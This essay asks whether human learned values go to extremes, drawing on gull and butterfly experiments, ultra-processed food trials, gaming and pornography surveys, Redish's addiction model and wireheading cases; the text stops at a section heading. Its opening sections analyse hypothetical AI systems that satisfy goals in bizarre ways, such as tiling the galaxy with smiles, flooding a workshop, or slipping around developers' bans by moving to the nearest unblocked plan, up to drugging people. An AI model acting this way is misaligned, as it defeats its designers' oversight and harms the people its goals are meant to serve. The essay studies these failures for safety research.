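# Human Minds as Evidence on Whether Learned Values Go to Extremes

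## What is extreme instantiation, and why look to people for evidence?

Extreme instantiation, also called edge instantiation, is the tendency for the highest-scoring way to meet a goal to be a strange extreme that the goal's author never had in mind. The idea comes from the literature on AI safety, where it supports the forecast that a sufficiently capable AI system will satisfy almost any goal in some bizarre way that ruins whatever the goal left out. Nobody can test this forecast directly without building such a system and giving it great power. People offer an indirect test because they learned their values from rough signals such as sweetness, pain and praise, not from a written formula. A few people have since gained the means to satisfy those values almost without limit, and what they did is documented.

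### Smiling faces and a full cauldron

The best-known example began as a serious proposal in Hibbard's (2001) *Super-intelligent Machines*, which suggested that engineers first train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more intelligent machines as their reward signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, objected that a very powerful machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. If the score rises with the number of smiles and matter is limited, the top-scoring plan is to make each face as small as possible, and a machine could follow that plan without any malfunction or malice.

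Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the objection self-contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that labelled examples do not determine how a concept applies to anything outside them. There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, and a concept can include or exclude each of them, so an astronomical number of concepts fit any set of training photographs. Some of those concepts count the tiny face as a smile and some do not, and which one a machine learns depends on how it generalizes. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of the human smile would not help much, since a machine could then fix real faces in a permanent grin.

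Hibbard is surely right that a very capable machine could tell the two kinds of face apart, but the dispute is about whether it would care about the difference. Hibbard had seen part of the danger in 2001, warning that a machine built to maximize average happiness might learn to bring about the deaths of unhappy people.

The smile example depends on a score with no ceiling, but a machine can also go to extremes when its goal is either met or not met. Nate Soares gave an example in a talk at Google, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group he then directed. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom runs a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Because the program can't be certain that the cauldron is full, it maximizes its *expected* score, which here is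 the probability that the cauldron is full. A few buckets might bring that probability to 99.9%. There could still be a slow leak, or "full" could mean slightly above the brim, so more water and a few spare brooms might bring it to 99.99%. The program would therefore flood the workshop to raise its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999.

The gain of 0.0009 is tiny, and it determines what the program does only because the score contains no term for a wet floor. If a flood lowered the score by even 0.001, the program would stop after the first few buckets. The disaster requires both a search that takes any improvement, however small, and a score that omits things its author cares about. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general point that when a score depends on only some of the variables, optimizing it will often drive the others to extreme values. The neglected variable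 was the size of a face in the smiles example, and it is the water on the floor in the workshop.

Telling the program not to try so hard does not reliably prevent extreme plans. One version of this approach is satisficing, which means accepting the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. A program that accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of success will accept a few buckets, but it will also accept the flood, so the outcome depends on which plan it finds first. Soares also points out that a system with a modest overall goal may contain subprocesses that maximize something else, such as memory efficiency.

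Forbidding the bad plans one at a time doesn't help much either. The system tends to switch to the nearest unblocked strategy, the closest harmful plan that is still allowed. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is human happiness. As the system grows more capable, it comes up with the idea of giving people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize every listed drug, and it starts to design a new one. They rule out drugging people by force, and it plans an advertising campaign to make heroin popular. Each patch seems to work until the system's options widen again.

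The argument applies only if the system selects plans by their consequences, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring plans, and the designers cannot state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square needs no further bans, because no other square serves the same purpose. As a human example, Arbital also cites firms, which often respond to a law against a profitable practice by switching to the closest one that is technically legal.

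A researcher replying beneath the article agreed with nearly all of this but drew a different conclusion. The researcher argued that sensible engineers will not build a machine that maximizes an explicit formula with exceptions added, because that design looks hopeless from the start. If nobody can define what they want, engineers will have to build something that does not maximize a definition. Human minds already work without maximizing one, which is a large part of why they are interesting as evidence.

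### When a good measure stops working

A second idea, Goodhart's law, explains why trouble can arrive without warning. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The most relevant here is extremal Goodhart, in which the link between a measure and what it stands for breaks down far outside familiar cases.

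A small example shows the mechanism. Let the measure be x, and let the true value be x − x²/40.

| Measure (x) | Amount subtracted (x²/40) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 100 | 250 | −150 |

Imagine someone who has only seen cases where x is between 0 and 10. In that range the measure and the true value rise together, with a correlation of about 0.996 if the cases are evenly spread. The best straight line through them predicts a true value of about 75 at x = 100, but the actual value is −150. The same relationship holds throughout, but its squared term is too small to notice between 0 and 10. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, and contrast it with a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs at extreme values.

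Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a human example. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The post also cites people's liking for sugar. Sweetness correlated with nutrition when sugar was scarce, but people with plenty of sugar eat enough to harm themselves.

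In the table, pushing the measure from 10 to 20 improves the true value, and even at x = 30 the true value is 7.5, no worse than at 10. So it matters how far the measure is pushed. Formal work on Goodhart's law tries to establish when optimizing a stand-in serves the real goal and when it does harm, as Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi explain in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. The degree of optimization also matters in the larger debate about AI. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and they distinguish it from a quantitative claim about how much optimization it would take to cause extinction. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still think that no real agent will come near that extreme.

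### Three processes behind human values

Arguments from human nature often run together three processes that differ in speed and in what they act on.

Over many generations, natural selection makes genes more common when they raise inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The organism need not care about fitness or have any concept of it. Soares's talk relies heavily on this point. Selection built human brains by the single standard of fitness, but people want love, justice, beauty, good food and many other things that went along with reproduction in the ancestral environment. They generally don't want copies of their genes, and many use birth control.

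Reinforcement within a lifetime acts on a single brain over hours to years. Natural selection gave a child the capacity to enjoy sweetness, but she became fond of the bakery on the corner by going there, enjoying the buns and going back. Her fondness is a learned value, meaning a lasting influence on choice that feedback builds up over many situations, rather than a written formula to maximize.

The third process is a person's own deliberate search for plans, as when the same child, grown up, works out how to reach the bakery before it closes. This search mostly uses values that the other processes supplied, though its results affect what she learns to like. Of the three processes, only this one closely resembles the broom's program, which compares imagined actions and picks one that scores high. Other people may also search on her behalf or against her interests. For example, a company may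 test hundreds of recipes to find the one customers can't stop eating, which is a far wider search than any customer makes.

The counterparts in AI training are reinforcement learning and gradient descent. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for what followed, and becomes more likely to act in ways that scored well. Hibbard describes it as a framework that separates an AI system's motives from its means of achieving them. Gradient descent adjusts the billions of numbers, or weights, inside a neural network, moving each one slightly in the direction that would have improved the last outputs. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that repeating these adjustments billions of times turns random weights into a system that reliably gives intelligent answers. Developers often combine the two methods, using rewards to determine the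 direction of the adjustments.

Neither procedure guarantees that the finished system will pursue the score as its own goal, just as natural selection did not produce people who pursue fitness. Soares uses selection as the model for training. Other alignment researchers think learning within a lifetime is the closer match. Which comparison we use matters because the two processes left very different records.

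### Two readings of the human record

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people have already done what the theory predicts. As AI Frontiers summarizes the argument, early humans who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, so people came to like the taste of sugar rather than to want energy itself. Once humans gained enough control over their surroundings, they made sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI system trained to win human approval might likewise find, once it had more power, that drugging people works best, or it might want something as remote from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar. Supporters of this view can also cite addiction, artificial stimuli that provoke stronger responses than natural ones, the collapse of birth rates in rich countries, and zealots who give up everything for a single cause.

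The opposite reading starts from the fact that most people live ordinary lives. Wants weaken as they are met, which psychologists call satiation. Values also compete. Someone who loves sweet things also wants healthy teeth, an evening with friends and a job to go to in the morning, and these other wants act as the kind of penalty that was missing for the wet floor. Most people who come into money or power do not devote all of it to one thing. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses hunger as its example. Natural selection shaped hunger for reproductive fitness, and nobody would call it an "aligned" motive, yet where food is cheap it is entirely compatible with being a good person. Some writers go further and treat human values as an existence proof that learning can produce trustworthy minds.

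The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Contraception shows that people's values diverged from the standard that shaped them, but it does not show an extreme outcome, in which one value is pushed so far that most other things people care about are lost. A couple who decide against children may keep their friendships, their work and their affection for each other. Severe addiction comes much closer to an extreme outcome, at least for one person. The evidence that values drift away from the process that produced them is therefore strong, but it leaves open how often the drift ends in what people themselves would consider ruin. The moderate reading is also incomplete, because a person who behaves moderately may have lacked only the opportunity to go to extremes, not the desire.

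### Three questions for each case

Three questions help to sort the cases.

Evidence about inherited drives may transfer poorly to values learned from experience, and vice versa. Natural selection fixed our taste for sweetness long before anyone refined sugar, so that taste could not adjust to it, whereas a fondness that someone learned last year can fade by next year.

**How hard, and how widely, did anyone search for ways to satisfy it?** This corresponds to how far x moves along the table. A diner who is content after comparing three restaurants barely tests the theory. It is a stronger test when chemists have screened thousands of compounds for the strongest effect, even if the person who takes the product made only one small choice.

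Inner restraint or outer limits can stop a person from taking a pursuit to extremes. Inner restraint is moderation that comes from the person's own values, including satiation and the pull of other things they care about. Outer limits are rivals, the law and a lack of means. Redwood Research adds to its hunger example that almost anyone who had to lie or steal to eat would probably do it. Plenty of food keeps hunger harmless, so its harmlessness is weak evidence of what a person would do without food.

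Several authors suspect that people avoid extremes mainly because of external limits. *Alignment is social*, a paper on the lessons of human society for AI, identifies the fundamental alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act for the good of others. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate tasks to people but don't yet constrain AI systems. Hibbard made a related point about ability in 2001. The highest IQ on record was about 200, only twice the average, while the largest computer might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. People have always dealt with others of roughly equal intelligence, and Hibbard thought it would be dangerous to give any person superhuman intelligence.

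Inner restraint and outside limits are not always easy to separate. A child who shares because her parents insist may become an adult who shares because she wants to, and the outside limit has then become part of her character. Someone who never met resistance might never have acquired that habit. A person who grew up under ordinary limits and then lost them, through a fortune or high office, is therefore a better test of inner restraint than one who has always had to answer to others.

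## Do evolved drives follow artificial stimuli to extremes?

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial stimulus that triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues coined the term around 1950, after finding that gull chicks peck harder at a painted rod than at a model of a parent's head. Such stimuli show that an evolved drive can lead an animal to something bizarre once its surroundings change. An experimenter can also make the stimulus larger, redder or faster step by step and measure where the response stops rising.

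### Gulls, butterflies and beetles

A gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which has a red spot in some species, and the parent then regurgitates food. Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of slightly altered model heads. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip, though it looked nothing like a head.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-Backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. In 30 seconds they pecked 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at a card model of an adult's head, a difference of about 27%. Tinbergen had guessed that the rod resembles a bill seen from below, but a model of the underside drew only 16.2 pecks. Ross-Smith also tried rods of seven widths. Pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 mm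 to about 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm, so the chicks did not simply prefer the thinnest rod.

The original gull experiments gave less clear results than their fame suggests. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated Tinbergen's test of bill-spot colour and found that chicks preferred black to red, as they had in his early data. Red came out ahead only when the researchers showed each colour equally often.

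Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends got a similar result with eggs. He decorated about 200 dummy eggs and put them in gull nests on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the birds ignored flat and square eggs but would do almost anything to retrieve a very large one with rounded corners.

The German biologist Dietrich Magnus tested the silver-washed fritillary, a butterfly whose males chase orange females. Freeman (1998), in *Butterflies as Signal Receivers*, describes the experiments, which Magnus published in German in 1958. He mounted models on a rotating arm outdoors and recorded which ones wild males approached. Shape made no difference. Males preferred larger models to smaller ones and faster fluttering to slower, up to the machine's limit of 40 beats a second. Magnus then built a device that spun the model instead, and the model's appeal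 kept growing up to 50 turns a second. Above that the males lost interest, presumably because their eyes could no longer make out the flicker, so the preference itself seems to have had no limit. Some butterflies of another family, the skippers, kept coming at still higher speeds, and many died when they hit the apparatus.

The best-known natural case is the male jewel beetles that the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw trying to mate with beer bottles in Dongara, Western Australia, in September 1981. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* explains that the males normally fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. When Gwynne and Rentz set out four of the stubby brown bottles in the open, two attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in all. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name*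 (2013) quotes their observation that no beetle left unless they removed it. One male held on to a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

That beetle is an extreme case, since he gave up both safety and any chance of offspring. But nobody counted the males that flew past the bottles, so we can't tell from this observation what share of males the bottles attract. When researchers measure a whole group, the preference is often partial. Female sticklebacks shown two dummy males court the larger one more, even when it is 25% longer than any male in their population, but they divide their attention roughly in proportion to size.

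An exaggerated signal does not always produce a stronger response. Cuckoo chicks are a textbook example of a natural supernormal stimulus, because their intense begging seems to drive foster parents to feed them. But *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that when researchers played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, the parents did not bring more food, and the males brought less.

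### Why the strongest response lies beyond the familiar

Psychologists found the same pattern in learned behaviour, where they call it peak shift. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking at a key lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, and nothing for pecking at 560. The reward makes the bird more inclined to peck at 550 and, to a lesser degree, at similar colours. The lack of reward makes it less inclined to peck at 560 and at similar colours, including 550. This second effect is weaker at wavelengths below 550, because they are further from 560.

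In the table below, the pull towards the rewarded colour peaks at an invented strength of 100, and the push away from the unrewarded colour peaks at 60. Both fade with distance from their peaks along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 nanometres.

| Wavelength (nm) | Pull | Push | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 41 | 8 | 33 |
| 540 | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| 550 | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 560 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

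The bird responds most at 540 nanometres, a colour for which it has never been rewarded. H. M. Hanson found this kind of shift in real pigeons in 1959. The closer the unrewarded colour was to the rewarded one, 550, the further the peak moved from 550 in the direction away from the unrewarded colour. Birds trained only on the rewarded colour showed no shift.

In the table the response falls again at 530, so this kind of shift does not run away. Magnus's butterflies did not behave like that, and Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, offer an explanation. They represent each stimulus by the activity it causes in an animal's sense cells. To find the overlap of two stimuli, they multiply the activities cell by cell and add up the products. The response to something new then depends on its overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one:

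d(s) = s·s₊ − s·s₋

A single cell might have an activity of 0.6 for the rewarded light and 0.3 for the unrewarded one. A new light that causes activity s then scores 0.6s − 0.3s, or 0.3s. The rewarded light scores 0.18, and the score keeps rising with the cell's activity, up to 0.30 at the maximum activity of 1. Changing the colour, by contrast, shifts activity from some cells to others, so the overlap with the rewarded colour eventually shrinks.

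The model also predicts that an animal rewarded for the *weaker* of two stimuli will respond most to an even weaker one, and rats trained with noises of 78 and 87 decibels did this. The model fits some other cases poorly, such as lines at different angles.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), a later review of experiments on insects, fish, birds and mammals, including humans, found both patterns. When a change merely rearranges stimulation, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger than the response to that stimulus. When a change adds intensity, the response often keeps increasing and can become considerably stronger. Ghirlanda and Enquist saw no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, and the patterns were largely the same for learned and inherited responses. Learning a value from experience therefore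 does not by itself protect an animal from exaggerated versions of what it learned to like.

Learned and inherited responses are corrected in different ways. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, pointed out that selection never penalized responses to stimuli that did not occur. A gull that preferred undersized eggs might sit on a pebble and lose its brood, but a preference for eggs the size of a football did no harm because there were none. The preference for larger eggs is a biological example of extremal Goodhart, since it worked for the eggs gulls encountered but can fail for much larger ones.

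Experience, by contrast, can correct a preference within days. Ross-Smith found that flat card heads attracted very young chicks, but older chicks, which had spent longer with their parents, pecked less at the card and more at realistic heads. Explicit rules give people a further defence. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, people in laboratory tasks show peak shift mainly when something hinders their use of a rule.

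### Ice cream and sweeteners

Yudkowsky and Soares use ice cream as an example as well as sucralose. They argue that nobody who knew only what early humans ate could have predicted that their descendants would want a frozen mixture of cream and sugar, and that nobody can predict from an AI system's training data what it will want. The gull experiments support part of this. A red rod with white rings is an odd thing for a chick to prefer, and after more than half a century biologists still disagree about the reason. Ross-Smith found some evidence that the rod resembles the worms and small fish that suit young chicks, but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the nervous system. However, peak shift makes the *direction* of a preference somewhat predictable, even when the object that best satisfies it is a surprise.

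The sweetener example is weaker evidence than it looks that drives go to extremes. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar, but manufacturers use very little of it because most people like a drink less once it passes a certain sweetness. People also had plenty of cheap sugar before sucralose. They buy the substitute largely because they want something sweet and also want to stay slim or protect their teeth, so its commercial success depends on people having several values at once.

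### What happens when people get engineered food

In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett (2010) argues that people live among supernormal stimuli they made themselves, from candy to pornography, whereas animals mostly meet such stimuli when an experimenter builds them. The best experiments on these stimuli involve food.

In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a ward of the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks on minimally processed food, in random order. The researchers matched the meals they offered for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and told people to eat as much as they liked. People ate about 500 more calories a day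 on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the minimally processed diet.

The trial is strong evidence that the food caused the overeating, at least over two weeks. It is weaker evidence that people overate because the food was irresistibly delicious, since participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had more calories per gram, so they may have eaten too much before they felt full.

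*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health* (Samuel Dicken and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial under more ordinary conditions. The researchers delivered food to the homes of 55 adults in England for eight weeks on each diet, and both diets followed the British government's nutritional advice. People lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food. Processing still made a difference, but with better-chosen products, people lost a little weight on ultra-processed food instead of gaining it. In a second trial that year, Jessica Preston and colleagues gave young men fixed amounts of food, and the men gained more fat on the ultra-processed diet even when calories were equal. Because the researchers set the portions, that result concerns how the body uses the food, not how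 hard people pursue it.

The effects outside the laboratory are very large. The World Health Organization estimated that 890 million adults, or 16% of the world's total, had obesity in 2022. In the United States, where engineered food is widespread, measurements by the National Center for Health Statistics from 2021 to 2023 showed that 40.3% of adults had obesity and 9.4% had severe obesity. Gallup's surveys, which use self-reported height and weight, found that the US rate fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37% in 2025, as use of appetite-suppressing drugs spread.

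Those drugs test fairly directly how much of the problem lies in appetite. John Wilding and colleagues (2021), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity*, gave 1,961 people advice on diet and exercise along with either a placebo or semaglutide, which imitates a gut hormone that signals fullness. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost 14.9% of their weight on average, and the placebo group 2.4%. In a follow-up of some of the participants, people who stopped the drug regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year. So for many people, advice and good intentions weren't enough to overcome the drive, and the drug weakened it only while they took it.

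Obesity on this scale is the best evidence in this area that evolved drives follow artificial stimuli to extremes. But a modest daily surplus of calories is enough to cause it, and most people with obesity work, raise children and care about the same range of things as their neighbours, rather than abandoning everything else for food. Obesity therefore doesn't usually qualify as an extreme outcome, however much it damages health.

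### Games, feeds and pornography

Video games, social media feeds and pornography offer exaggerated versions of achievement, company and sex. In one respect, they are a better test than food of whether artificial stimuli capture people, because a person can give them up completely.

*Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Stevens et al., 2021) pooled 53 studies and estimated that about 3% of people have the disorder, or about 2% when counting only studies with stricter sampling. The disorder may also be temporary. *A prospective study of the motivational and health dynamics of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Weinstein et al., 2017) surveyed a large sample of American adults twice, six months apart, and none of the few who met the proposed criteria in the first survey still met them in the second. For ordinary players, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre et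 al., 2022) combined publishers' records with surveys of nearly 39,000 people and found that playing time had little or no effect on how they felt. These people were volunteers from only seven games, so they don't represent all players, and the average could hide a few people who suffer badly.

The figures for pornography are similar. *Problematic pornography use across countries, genders, and sexual orientations* (Bőthe et al., 2024) surveyed more than 82,000 people in 42 countries and classed 3.2% as at risk of problematic use. The respondents chose to take part in a survey about sex, so the true share could be higher or lower. To test for withdrawal, David Fernandez and colleagues (2023) asked regular users, chosen at random from a group of 176 students, to abstain for a week. On average, those who abstained reported no more withdrawal symptoms than those who carried on as usual. A week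 may be too short for symptoms to appear, and students may differ from people in treatment, but the result is evidence against the idea that regular use generally amounts to capture.

Social media feeds seem to have a smaller effect on far more people. In *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) paid some people to cut their use of social media and offered others a tool for limiting their own screen time. Those who got the tool used their phones less, which they would have had no reason to do if they were already spending as much time as they wanted. From their model, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, which is a large share but less than half.

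Roughly 2% to 3% of people get into serious trouble with games or pornography, while about 40% of American adults have obesity, probably partly because nobody can stop eating. Of the rest, some lose interest, as Ross-Smith's chicks did when they pecked less at each new model as a session went on. Others make rules for themselves. In government surveys from 2013 to 2016, nearly half of American adults said they had tried to lose weight in the past year. Many people now take a drug. A person who installs a screen limit or starts semaglutide is using deliberate planning against one of her own drives, which a butterfly can't do. Barrett puts her hope in this ability and thinks the most important step is recognizing a supernormal stimulus, but the drug trials suggest that recognition alone often isn't enough.

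### Who does the searching

Magnus varied the colours, sizes and speeds himself, so his male butterflies only had to fly towards whatever looked best. Consumers are in much the same position, because companies do most of the searching for the strongest stimulus. In *Salt Sugar Fat*, Michael Moss (2013) describes how the market researcher Howard Moskowitz developed a new flavour of the soft drink Dr Pepper. His team prepared 61 versions that differed slightly in sweetness and flavouring, and ran 3,904 tastings in four cities to find the one people liked most.

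Social media feeds take this further because software creates a new ranking of posts for each user. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with newest-first feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed, so the ranking held attention without having the influence over opinion that many people had feared.

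The strongest optimizer in these cases is thus partly outside the person, and it selects for sales or time spent, not for what the person would want on reflection. This makes obesity and scrolling weaker evidence that human values push *themselves* to extremes. It also means that ordinary moderation has rarely been tested against a search as thorough as a company can run. The same market sells sweeteners, screen limits and appetite drugs to people who want to resist, because companies can profit from that wish too.

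## Does addiction show a learned value escaping its limits?

Addictive drugs act directly on the chemistry that the brain uses to learn what is worth having, whereas engineered food and social media reach people through their senses. Nobody is born wanting cocaine, so a craving for it is learned, and it may be the best human candidate for a learned value that grows without limit. The neuroscientist A. David Redish built a mathematical model of how such a craving could grow, and other researchers have since tested it.

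### Learning from surprise

The model starts from the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, explains it with a soda machine. If you pay for one can and two come out, you will be keener to use the machine next time. If nothing comes out, you will be less keen. If you get the one can you expected, you still enjoy the drink, but you learn nothing about the machine. In symbols, the error is

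δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value the animal had learned to expect in its old situation, r is the reward it has just received, and V(s′) is the value it expects from its new situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal then adds a fraction η of the error δ to its old estimate, so V(s) becomes V(s) + ηδ. Once the estimate is right, δ is zero and learning stops.

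Computer scientists developed this rule for training machines. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that certain brain cells that release dopamine seem to signal δ. The cells fire in a burst when a monkey gets fruit juice it did not expect. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, they fire at the light instead of the juice.

### A surprise that never wears off

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected them. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), represented this surge by an extra term, D, that learning cannot cancel:

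δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The "max" takes the larger of the two quantities, so the error never falls below D, however much the animal already expects. Suppose food and a drug each give a reward of 1, nothing of value follows either one, η is 0.5, and the drug also has a D of 0.2.

| Times taken | Error for food | Learned value of food | Error for drug | Learned value of drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
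| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 10.75 |

At the fourth dose the animal expects 1.05, so the first quantity is 0.15 and the minimum of 0.2 applies. That dose and every later one raise the expected value by 0.1. The runaway growth depends on that minimum. If D were simply added to the reward, the drug's value would settle at 1.2, making it a slightly better reward than food.

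In Redish's simulations D was only 0.025, a fortieth of the ordinary reward, but the simulated user still chose the drug more often as it gained experience, and became less sensitive to the drug's price. The user could still choose a large enough alternative reward over the drug, which Redish suggested might explain why some patients stay off cocaine when a clinic pays them in vouchers. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the drug's value really grows forever, since the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated user behaved in much the same way.

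Gambling addiction is difficult to explain with the model, because some people become addicted to slot machines, which deliver no chemical D. *Disordered gambling* objects that the model seems to treat drugs as uniquely addictive.

### Testing the model

The model predicts that an effect called blocking should not occur with drugs. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the light together with a tone before each meal. The rat learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the food, leaving no error to learn from. A drug should always leave an error of at least D, so a rat that gets a drug instead of food should learn about the tone anyway.

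Leigh Panlilio and colleagues (2007) tried this with cocaine and found ordinary blocking. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that delivered equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. On Redish's model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose adds something. Instead, the rats valued it less, as they would a lever that had begun to deliver less food. A revised model by Dezfouli and colleagues, *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), assumes that long-term use raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal, and does predict blocking with cocaine.

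Cocaine may have been the wrong drug for the test, because it slows the removal of dopamine, whereas nicotine makes dopamine cells fire in bursts. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, therefore compared nicotine with food in 134 rats. They measured how often each rat chose a lever that switched on the second signal. A rat that had learned nothing would choose it 50% of the time. With food, rats chose it 59% of the time after blocking and 69% without blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%, and the researchers concluded that nicotine resists blocking. But both nicotine figures are so close to 50% that there was hardly any learning to block. The best evidence for their conclusion came from the seven rats that had responded most to nicotine, which chose the lever 74% of the time. Redish takes this result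 as a sign that the model fits a vulnerable minority, but seven rats are weak evidence for that.

Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, looked for the runaway signal by recording single dopamine cells while rats heard one sound that predicted sugar water and another that predicted remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid. The rats worked harder for the drug than for the sugar, but the cells responded about equally to the two sounds. In a second experiment, one sound signalled water and a second sound signalled the same water with a dose of the drug. The cells responded slightly more to the second sound, but this also happened in rats that had only ever received salt water in place of the drug.

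The overall level of response did change. In rats with a history of opioids, dopamine cells fired more in response to nearly everything, including sugar and a sound that predicted nothing. One rat that had taken plenty of the drug didn't show the stronger firing or any special eagerness for the drug. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids amplify responses to rewards in general. If so, drug users may be more easily excited by whatever surrounds their drug use, which could cause a relapse even if the drug's value hasn't grown without limit.

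### Wireheading in rats and people

Wireheading means acting directly on one's own reward signal instead of on the things that normally produce it. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a brief current. Olds later reported that some rats pressed up to 5,000 times an hour and some kept going for 24 hours without rest. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day in which they could press for either food or current. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour pressing for current and starved.

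That outcome is extreme, but it depended on the electrode's position and the short mealtime. Rats with electrodes in another region, the septal area, took enough time off to eat.

A few people have had similar access. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in psychiatric and neurological patients from the 1950s on. One young man, whom Heath was trying to make heterosexual, pressed the stimulation button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman with an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

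Both were ill before they got the electrodes, and two cases can't show how most people would respond. Few people who hear about such cases want an electrode, perhaps because they judge the idea by what they already care about. But the woman asked for help in resisting, which suggests that a person's other values can survive even when stimulation takes over their behaviour.

### Wanting without liking

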